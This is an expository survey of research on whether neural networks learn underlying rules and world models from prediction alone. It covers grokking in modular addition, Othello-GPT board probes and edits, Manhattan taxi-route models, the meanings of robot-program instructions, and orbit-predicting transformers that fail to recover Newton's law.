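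The shortest description of a set of documents may also include their writers' mistakes. Suppose that 30% of writers forget to carry in certain sums. If a model gives the correct total a probability of 99% and the usual wrong total 1%, encoding the writers' totals with those probabilities takes an average of 2 bits per sum. With probabilities of 70% and 30%, it takes only 0.88 bits. So the best predictor of these documents has to account for the mistake. It may well contain the law of addition too, since the wrong total is the right one with a carry missing.

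Finally, several laws may fit the same text. If every sum in a corpus is less than 113, ordinary addition and addition that starts again from 0 on reaching 113 predict the text equally well. The text then can't determine which rule a model learns, though a bias towards short rules might. The same problem arises when different states of a system allow the same next tokens.

### Grokking

Modular addition is addition that starts again from 0 after reaching a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Modular addition has become a standard test of rule learning because of grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported. In grokking, a network gets all its training examples right but fails on new ones. Then, after much more training on the same examples, it quite suddenly gets the new ones right too.

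Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned to add modulo 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained it on 30% of them. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. They then took the trained network apart and found that it adds by turning around a circle:

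1. It converts each number to a position on the circle. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. With k = 14, adding 1 to the number moves the position by 14/113 of a full turn.
2. It combines the two turns using identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). Because 113 steps always bring the position back to where it started, the total starts again from 0 automatically.
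3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies and gives the highest probability to the answer with the highest total.

The most closely examined network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Frequency 14 alone barely separates 37 from 45, because it gives 37 a score of 1 and 45 a score of 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores 1.4.

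To check the account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them, lowering the loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the procedure. Although addition isn't usually taught this way, the procedure is a law in the sense used here because it is compact and works for every pair of numbers.

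The law also formed well before the sudden improvement. For the first 1,400 passes, the network mostly memorised. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the five frequencies harmed its predictions on the training examples more and more, so it was increasingly using the procedure for those examples. It still did badly on new pairs because the memorised solution interfered. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only when the memorised part faded, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes. A network that scores poorly on unfamiliar cases may therefore have partly learned a law.

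Chughtai, Chan and Nanda later extended the account to other operations, such as successive rearrangements of a list, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images, when the numbers were given as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a transformer had reduced multiplication, which had looked more complicated, to addition by treating numbers as powers of the same number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 = 3⁵, which is 5.

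Networks don't always learn modular addition in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms, and looks for a more abstract procedure that those mechanisms share.

### A measured break-even point

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking by a trade-off much like the one between a list and a rule, but measured by the size of the network's parameters instead of in bits. Their networks train with weight decay, a common technique that penalises large parameters. As the training set grows, a memorising solution needs larger parameters to give equally confident answers, while the trigonometric solution does not. They confirmed the first half of this with networks trained on random answers, which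 offer no rule to learn, and the second with networks that had learned the rule. On their account, grokking happens because the rule needs smaller parameters than memorising does but takes longer to learn.

The theory implies that at some number of training examples, the break-even point, the two solutions are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking a network that had learned addition modulo 113 perfectly and training it further on only some of the pairs. When the smaller set fell below the break-even point, accuracy on the pairs left out dropped to nearly zero. Nothing in the smaller set contradicted the rule, so the network lost it because there were too few examples for the rule to be the more efficient solution.

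They also trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the break-even point. At least six of the 200 settled at middling accuracy on new pairs, including one at 83%, apparently using a mixture of the two solutions. The theory had implied that such mixtures might exist, before anyone had seen one.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another technique that discourages memorisation, but other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient training itself has a similar but weaker effect.

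Language models are also unlikely to grok this cleanly. Varma and colleagues' account applies only when there are no useful solutions between memorising and following the rule, and addition of ordinary numbers has many such intermediate solutions. The long delay also depends on repeating a small training set. When Nanda and colleagues gave a network new five-digit sums at every step, it improved on training and unseen examples at the same time, but the delay appeared when they limited it to 700 examples.

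### How much a model can store

A shortage of storage alone could push a model towards learning rules. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured capacity by removing everything a model could generalise from, so that it could only memorise. They estimate that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) arrive at 2 bits per parameter for facts such as the capital of the USA. The estimates measure different things, and the gap between them is small compared with the quantities involved.

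At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 250 billion bits. That is a quarter of a bit for each token in a corpus of one trillion tokens, so the model can't store most of its training text. But it has room for any small domain. All one million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 would take up less than 0.005% of its capacity. Storing the sums of all pairs of five-digit numbers would take nearly 50 billion parameters.

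Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they reach capacity and only then begin to generalise. This can't be what happened in grokking. The dimensions of Nanda and colleagues' network imply about 227,000 parameters, enough to store some 800,000 bits, while the answers in its training set amount to only 26,000 bits. The capacity estimate comes from larger models, but it would have to be thirty times too high for the network to have run out of space.

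### Model size and rare tasks

Even a model with enough parameters for a rule may fail to learn it if the relevant examples are rare. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains this mathematically for a simplified network that learns several tasks. Each task consists of features, and a feature's value is the task's frequency times how much the feature helps with that task. A network with room for N features learns the N most valuable ones.

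Suppose one task makes up 92% of the examples and another 8%, and in each task the first feature has a value of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and the fourth 1/16. Weighted by each task's share of the examples, the common task's features have values of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has a value of 0.08. A network with room for three features uses them all for the common task, and it needs room for a fourth to begin learning the rare one.

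Small networks in the experiments learned something from rare examples, but training on common tasks overwrote it before the next rare examples arrived. Larger networks kept more of it and could build on it.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. The tasks were modular addition and comparing two items in a hidden order, both written with 100 arbitrary tokens. The researchers kept back half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks well enough to answer the unseen examples. For modular addition, grokking occurred only in larger models, and only when the task appeared often in the training data. Models learned the comparison task less well when the examples came in widely separated batches, even though the total number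 was the same.

These results qualify the break-even calculation, which counts distinct examples and ignores how often each one appears. They also suggest that memorisation can help a model learn a law by keeping rare examples until there are enough to reveal a pattern. Huang and colleagues did not test the largest language models, and their tasks were simpler than most things people write about.

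### Rules first, memorisation later

Generalisation sometimes comes first. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language of 60 words in six categories. Every sentence had one word from each category. Five categories always came in the same order, and the sixth came either at the beginning or at the end.

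In this language, counting bits distinguishes learning the grammar from memorising sentences. A model that has learned nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits for a sentence. A model that has learned only the grammar needs 1 bit for the position of the sixth category and log₂ 10 bits for each of the six words, a total of 20.93 bits. If a model needs fewer bits than that for training sentences, it must have learned which sentences were in the training set.

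At first, the number of bits the models needed to encode a sentence fell together for training sentences and new ones, towards 20.93. Later, the larger models needed fewer than 20.93 bits for training sentences but more bits than before for new ones, while the smallest model stayed close to 20.93 for both. Capacity probably explains the difference. The training set contained half of the 100,000 possible combinations of words from the five ordered categories, and recording which half takes about 100,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest model could store only about 7,000 bits and the largest about 700,000.

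The largest model learned the grammar first even though it could have stored the training set, the reverse of the order Morris and colleagues report. This is probably because the grammar is easy to learn bit by bit. Noticing that two words belong to the same category immediately improves many predictions. By contrast, the trigonometric procedure for modular addition is useful only once several parts work together. The later loss of the grammar may be less typical of language models, because Wang and colleagues used no weight decay and went through the training sentences about 128 times.

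## Small models trained on games, maps and programs

The networks that learned modular addition compute one answer from two numbers. In much of what documents describe, however, each event changes the situation and so affects what can happen next. To find out whether prediction alone can teach a model to track such changes, researchers train small models from scratch on sequences that follow known rules, such as lists of legal moves in a board game. They then check whether the model has recovered the states behind the sequences. They can check every answer against the rules and use the full training data to test whether the model is just recalling it. Neither is fully possible for a model trained on much of the internet.

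### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game begins with four discs in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play on.

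The model Othello-GPT receives a game as a list of the squares played. Each square is an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 and C5 are neighbours, or that discs have colours. If Black opens at C5, the disc on D5 turns black, but the list contains only "C5". White can then play at C4, C6 or E6. Working out these moves requires knowing which player holds each square, and that information is not in the list.

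Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the model was just recalling games from its training data, they trained another one without the games that open at C5, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on those games was only 0.02%. Some boards from the excluded games can also arise from other openings, but the excluded sequences of moves were new to the model.

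### Reading the board with a probe

A probe is a simple predictor trained to estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. In Othello-GPT, this activity consists of 512 numbers for each move in the list, which the network's eight layers update in turn. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the numbers, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer of processing got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

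*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had done so badly. The network records each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. If ownership is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the turn is +1 for Black and −1 for White, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, which a weighted sum cannot compute. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" got up to 99.6% of squares right.

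A probe's score means little without a comparison. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes placing it between a floor, which is what simple facts about the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input can predict. In Othello, guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. The moves fully determine the board, so the ceiling is 100%, and the best linear probe scores 99% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. A stricter floor that also used who played on each square, but ignored the flips, would leave a smaller gap.

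A powerful enough probe could get a perfect score even if the network doesn't compute the board, because the moves determine the board and the probe could work it out from any internal record of them. The network might also compute the board without using it to choose moves.

### Editing the board

Experimenters can address both doubts by changing the network's internal numbers while it runs. Suppose Black has opened at C5, and an experimenter changes the numbers so that the probe reports a white disc on D5. White's legal moves on the original board are C4, C6 and E6. On the altered board, they would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If the network uses the board that the probe has found, its predictions should change to the second set. If the probe had worked out the board itself, or the network ignored it, there would be no reason to expect this change.

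Li and colleagues tried edits of this kind on 1,000 positions from legal play. They took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Each wrong move therefore counts as two errors. The edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or one wrong move in about 17 positions. In another 1,000 cases, the edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, so the model cannot have memorised moves for them from game transcripts. The average there was 0.06 errors.

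Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit, adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the numbers in each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that a map or a mechanical model of the solar system is useful only to someone who can read it, and asks what does the reading inside a network. In Othello-GPT, the later layers do. When researchers edit the network's internal record of the board, those layers produce moves that are legal on the edited board. The "stochastic parrot" account is therefore false of this model, which uses an internal record of the game to predict moves.

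The edits show how the network uses the board state but not how it computes it, which it may do with many partial rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites later work that found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragmented. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network doesn't always need the board to find them. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a rougher rule may be enough. Edits still worked late in the game, which suggests that the network uses the board alongside a shortcut.

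*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, all learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model's success at predicting legal moves can be a poor guide to whether it tracks the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. A system that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

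Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations. They use two tests, based on a theorem that any two different states can be told apart by some sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other:

- **Compression** checks whether the model treats sequences that lead to the same state alike. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes, with the same destination, have the same streets ahead of them, so the model should allow the same continuations for both.
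- **Distinction** checks whether the model tells different states apart. If two taxis are at different corners, the model should allow some routes for one that it doesn't allow for the other, and these should match the real streets.

They trained models on directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave a start and a destination, followed by compass directions such as N or SE. One set of sequences followed the shortest routes, another followed the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third followed random routes. For new pairs of start and destination, the model trained on the shortest routes gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

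They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, the one trained on random games and one that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. The table gives the results. "Forced moves" means that each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal move the model rated least likely. A perfect score for compression or distinction is 1.

| Training data | Valid sequences, no forced moves | Valid sequences, 10% forced moves | Compression | Distinction |
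|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99% | 6% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 96% | 4% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random routes | 99% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 1% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 100% | 99% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The models trained on shortest routes and championship games appear competent until something forces them to depart from their usual routes or moves. They behave as if they had learned a heuristic with a narrow range, one of the four hypotheses. The random-route taxi model is harder to classify. It handles occasional detours well, but when Vafa and colleagues forced 75% of moves, only 51% of its routes were valid.

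They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route model's directions. Their software used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they instead added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent, not just that the model made occasional mistakes.

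The compression scores need careful interpretation. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations and counted the pair as a failure if even one produced a disagreement. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of producing a disagreement, about half of the pairs would fail (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5), which matches the random-route model's score. The tests also used wandering routes, which were absent from the shortest-route models' training data. A model that had learned the streets should handle these routes, but a model that fails may still have learned something about the streets.

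### Where the taxi model goes wrong

A model can give a wrong turn because its map is bad or because it has lost track of its position on a good one, and the directions alone may not show which. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-route model's internal activity and found that its map was good. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the represented position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 200 cases, the model gave the correct turn from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the features of random intersections and 0% without an edit.

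The network's activity also encoded how the streets connect. Given an intersection and a direction, a probe correctly identified the next intersection in 89.2% of cases, at intersections that were not in the probe's training data. A separate part of the activity encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

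According to Beckmann and colleagues, most illegal turns occur because the model loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, where they overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, interference from another intersection can lead to a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happens most when the taxi is on a long route and still far from its destination, a situation that is rare in the training data. The same problem may also explain why random mistakes produced a much better map than the model's own mistakes did.

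Their account changes what the compression result means. They examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same place, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the model placed the taxi at the correct intersection for both routes. The errors came later, when it continued the routes. When they moved the destinations farther away without changing the routes already taken, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

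The researchers also strengthened the signal for the correct position after each move. The share of ordinary test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on routes with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour routes still failed, so the model probably has other problems besides losing track of its position.

The two models trained on shortest routes did much worse. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 12.7% of intersections in one model and 17.1% in the other, so the original criticism still applies to them. The random-route model had learned most of the street map, but it hasn't fully learned a domain law either, because its errors cluster in cases we can describe in advance.

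Other changes also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved performance on the taxi task, while widening them made little difference. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a model to predict several tokens at once improved its compression score and its handling of occasional detours, even on shortest-route data. The poor results of 2024 were therefore partly due to the particular networks and training methods used.

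### What instructions mean

Computer programs are a closer parallel to documents, because their text has a meaning that it doesn't spell out. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used a simple language for steering a robot around a grid. Its five instructions are move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training example showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The text never showed where the robot was between instructions.

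After training on 500,000 random programs, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activity as it wrote each instruction, to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The most powerful probe averaged 82.3% accuracy and a linear probe 63.2%. In the second half of training, these scores rose together with the model's ability to write correct programs.

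These results could also arise if the model stored only a list of the instructions so far and the probe learned during its own training what they do. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the model, the programs and the recorded activity the same but gave the instructions new meanings. They then ran the programs again and trained new probes to read the robot's new states from the same activity. If the activity contained only a list of instructions, the new probes should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original probes learned the old ones.

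The new probes were less accurate. When "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings, the linear probe fell from 63.2% to 57.3%, and the most powerful one from 82.3% to 80.6%. They fell to 53.1% and 76.1% when the meanings changed more drastically, so that, for example, "turn right" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn left".

The drops are evidence that the model had learned something about the original meanings, but the control has weaknesses. With the original meanings, the two marker instructions leave the robot's position and direction unchanged. In the drastic version, all five instructions move or turn it, so its state is harder for any probe to track. The most powerful probe's 76.1% in that version also suggests that a probe can do much of the interpreting itself. Swapping left and right avoids the difference in difficulty, but the new path is often a mirror image of the old one,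 so the new states would be fairly easy to read even if the model had learned only the original meanings. The gap between the results for the original and swapped meanings is better evidence, because it widened as the model got better at writing programs.

Changing the meanings of instructions, unlike editing Othello-GPT's board, doesn't show whether the model uses the states that the probe reads. But the study bears on Bender and Koller's claim that a learner could get the meaning of code from tests only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard trained a standard transformer to predict the next token, and the examples of what programs did were just part of the text.

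*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gives large language models the rules of a small programming language in which familiar keywords have swapped meanings. It tests whether the models follow those rules or the usual meanings they learned in training.

### From small models to human documents

The small models show that a system trained only to predict sequences can learn the states behind them, but not how often large language models do so.

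Human documents may resemble championship games more than random ones, because people mostly write about sensible actions, just as strong players mostly make good moves. The models trained on purposeful sequences learned the least. A random game shows what happens after a foolish move, which an expert would seldom make. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the championship corpus had only about 140,000 games in total, compared with 20 million random games for training. A large text corpus also contains accident reports, beginners' questions and fiction, which describe many foolish actions.

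Othello-GPT had other advantages over a language model. Its lists of moves contained everything needed to work out the board, while a newspaper report leaves out most of what happened. It also trained on a single game, so it could use all its capacity for that game. A language model may see only a few documents about a particular subject, and Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that models are least likely to learn rare tasks.

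The failures of small models don't settle the question either. A large model might have the depth and the variety of examples that the shortest-route taxi models lacked. Vafa and colleagues also tested large models of the time on a puzzle about seating three people in three seats, which allows only six arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues settled the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged further statements consistently in only 21% of cases. The researchers could examine only GPT-4's answers, so the result doesn't show whether it failed to track the arrangements or misread the clues. The evidence that the taxi model's map was incoherent also came from the model's outputs.

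Researchers can still use probes and edits on large models if they have access to the models' internal activity. In Othello, they can calculate the correct board after every move and compare it with the probe's output. It is much less clear what a probe should look for in a conversation between two friends, because there is no agreed list of the facts that determine what can happen next.

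## Planetary orbits: good prediction without Newton's law

A rule can give excellent predictions and still leave out what causes the things it predicts. In the early seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and this was enough to predict where the planets would be. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force between the Sun and each planet,

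F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Kepler's ellipses are a predictive law, which we can use to work out where a planet will go as long as nothing interferes with it. Newton's law is also causal, because we can use it to work out what would happen if something changed. If the Sun suddenly had 5% more mass, we couldn't work out the Earth's new orbit from Kepler's laws, because they don't include the Sun's mass. If we treat the Earth's present orbit as a circle, Newton's law implies that the Earth would move onto an ellipse that brings it up to 9% closer to the Sun, and that the year would shorten from 365 days to about 332.

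### Predicting positions

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, so every position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

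The transformer predicted the planets' positions very well, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Its R², the share of the variation in positions that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999. Even a crude predictor would get a high R² here, because planets don't move far between observations. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, a system that always repeated the last position would score about 0.998. But the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that system's, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

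The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet in the training data followed an exact ellipse. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law therefore fit the data equally well.

### Five formulas for gravity

To find out what the transformer had learned, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces. They began with the eight planets of our solar system and gave the model the correct strength and direction of the force at 1% of the positions. It predicted the forces at the remaining positions poorly. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and copied from the two most similar labelled examples, did well. So the labels were sufficient for a method that used the right quantities.

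They then fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. They did this for five samples of predictions and got five formulas:

- F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)
- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))
- F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
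- F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

Three of these formulas don't depend on distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass in units of the Sun's mass, the second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet in the data. Vafa and colleagues say that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, and a search for a formula will return one even if the predictions follow no simple rule. The formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the model has a different law for each sample.

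The test of force size was also harder for the transformer than for the simple method. A planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so positions alone don't reveal m₁. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test system in the training data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the masses. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least decreases with distance, but much too fast. If the distance grows from 2 to 10, the force falls to 4% of its earlier value under Newton's law, but to 0.03% under this formula.

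The unknown masses can't explain the poor arrows for our own solar system either. Vafa and colleagues scaled those arrows so that the longest one on each orbit had a length of 1, which removes the masses from the problem.

### The inductive bias probe

Forces are only one thing a model might predict from the state of a solar system. Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, called an inductive bias probe, of whether a model relies on a particular set of states when it learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several rules fit the few examples it has seen. The experimenter invents many small tasks in which the right output depends only on the state, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each, and compares the copies' predictions for new inputs.

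An example shows how the scoring works. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), an article about the study, describes a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. A listener hears only the calls. Suppose the frog starts on pad 1, and take four inputs:

- A: "right", which ends on pad 2
- B: "right, stay", also on pad 2
- C: "right, right", which ends on pad 3
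- D: "right, right, stay", also on pad 3

Each task labels every pad 0 or 1. A copy of the model learns from a few other sequences of calls and then predicts the labels for A, B, C and D. Here are invented results for the four possible ways to label pads 2 and 3.

| Correct labels | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad 2 is 0, pad 3 is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pad 2 is 0, pad 3 is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
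| Pad 2 is 1, pad 3 is 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pad 2 is 1, pad 3 is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

**Respecting state** measures how often inputs in the same state get the same prediction. The two same-state pairs, A–B and C–D, give eight comparisons over four tasks. Six agree, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75.

**Distinguishing state** is 1 minus the share of agreement between inputs in different states. The pairs are A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D, which makes sixteen comparisons. Eight of them agree, so the score is 1 − 8/16 = 0.5.

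A model that tracked the frog perfectly would score 1 for respecting state and 0.5 for distinguishing state, because the two pads have the same label in half of the tasks. A model that always answered 0 would also score 1 for respecting state, but 0 for distinguishing it, so the probe needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If the rescaling is linear, the scores in the example become 0.5 and 1.

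Orbits don't have a short list of possible states, so Vafa and colleagues compared how similar the orbit transformer's predictions were with how similar the states were. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small tasks, each using a simple formula to calculate an output from the planet's state. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

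### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the row of pads, which they call a lattice, and to Othello. They tested transformers, which can look back at the whole sequence, and four types of network that process it one token at a time and update a running memory (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2). After training on move sequences, every network always chose a legal next move on the lattice and did so at least 99% of the time in Othello.

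For comparison, the researchers gave the same small tasks to untrained networks, which start from random numbers and have never processed a game. Each cell in the table gives the untrained network's score, then the trained network's. The lattice has five pads.

| Network | Lattice, respecting | Lattice, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
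| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the lattice, training made every network treat equal positions more alike, and only the transformer became worse at telling different positions apart. All the networks did better with fewer pads. In Othello, training made every network worse at telling different boards apart, and it gave the transformer no advantage in treating equal boards alike. An untrained network can score highly for distinguishing states because its predictions are erratic, so part of this drop may be due to the trained networks being more consistent.

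The Othello result seems to conflict with the evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose its moves, but other results in the same study help reconcile the two. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on three questions about the board, this time with labels for every move of a game. The trained transformer correctly identified which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. The figures were 96.5% and 85.5% for identifying which half of the board held more of Black's discs, and 99.6% and 96.7% for a question about the edge squares.

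So the transformer had learned something about the board that helped it with new questions. The low probe scores show that it doesn't automatically use what it learned when it has only 100 labelled examples, but they don't establish that it has no representation of the board.

### States that allow the same next moves

Instead of the full state, a network might track only which moves are allowed next. A frog on pad 2, 3 or 4 of a five-pad row can call "left", "right" or "stay" next, while a frog on either end pad has fewer options. Next-token prediction therefore gives a network less reason to distinguish the three middle pads from each other than from the end pads. Different Othello boards can likewise allow exactly the same moves.

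Vafa and colleagues found that networks tend to merge states that allow the same next moves. They scored how well networks distinguished these states and, separately, states that allow different moves. On Othello boards, the transformer scored 0.46 when the allowed moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. On the lattice, the scores were 0.63 and 0.71. The other four networks showed the same pattern in both settings. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the drawn boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the right set of moves.

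The merging can't be complete, because after one call of "left", a frog from pad 2 is at the end of the row, while a frog from pad 3 can go left again. A network that always predicts legal calls must therefore keep track of the frog's position somehow. But each prediction requires only a small part of that information: whether the frog is at an end. When the network learns a new task from a few examples, it may well use that part, because it affects the network's output most.

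A model trained to predict text learns distinctions only as far as they affect that text. If doctors' notes described two illnesses in exactly the same sentences, training on those notes would not lead a language model to distinguish them, however different their causes.

### Large language models and ten labelled points

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, with the Sun at the origin, and gave an "outcome" for ten of them. Each outcome was the size of the gravitational force, but the researchers didn't tell the models this. Each model had to fill in the missing values for five solar systems, and most of the results were poor.

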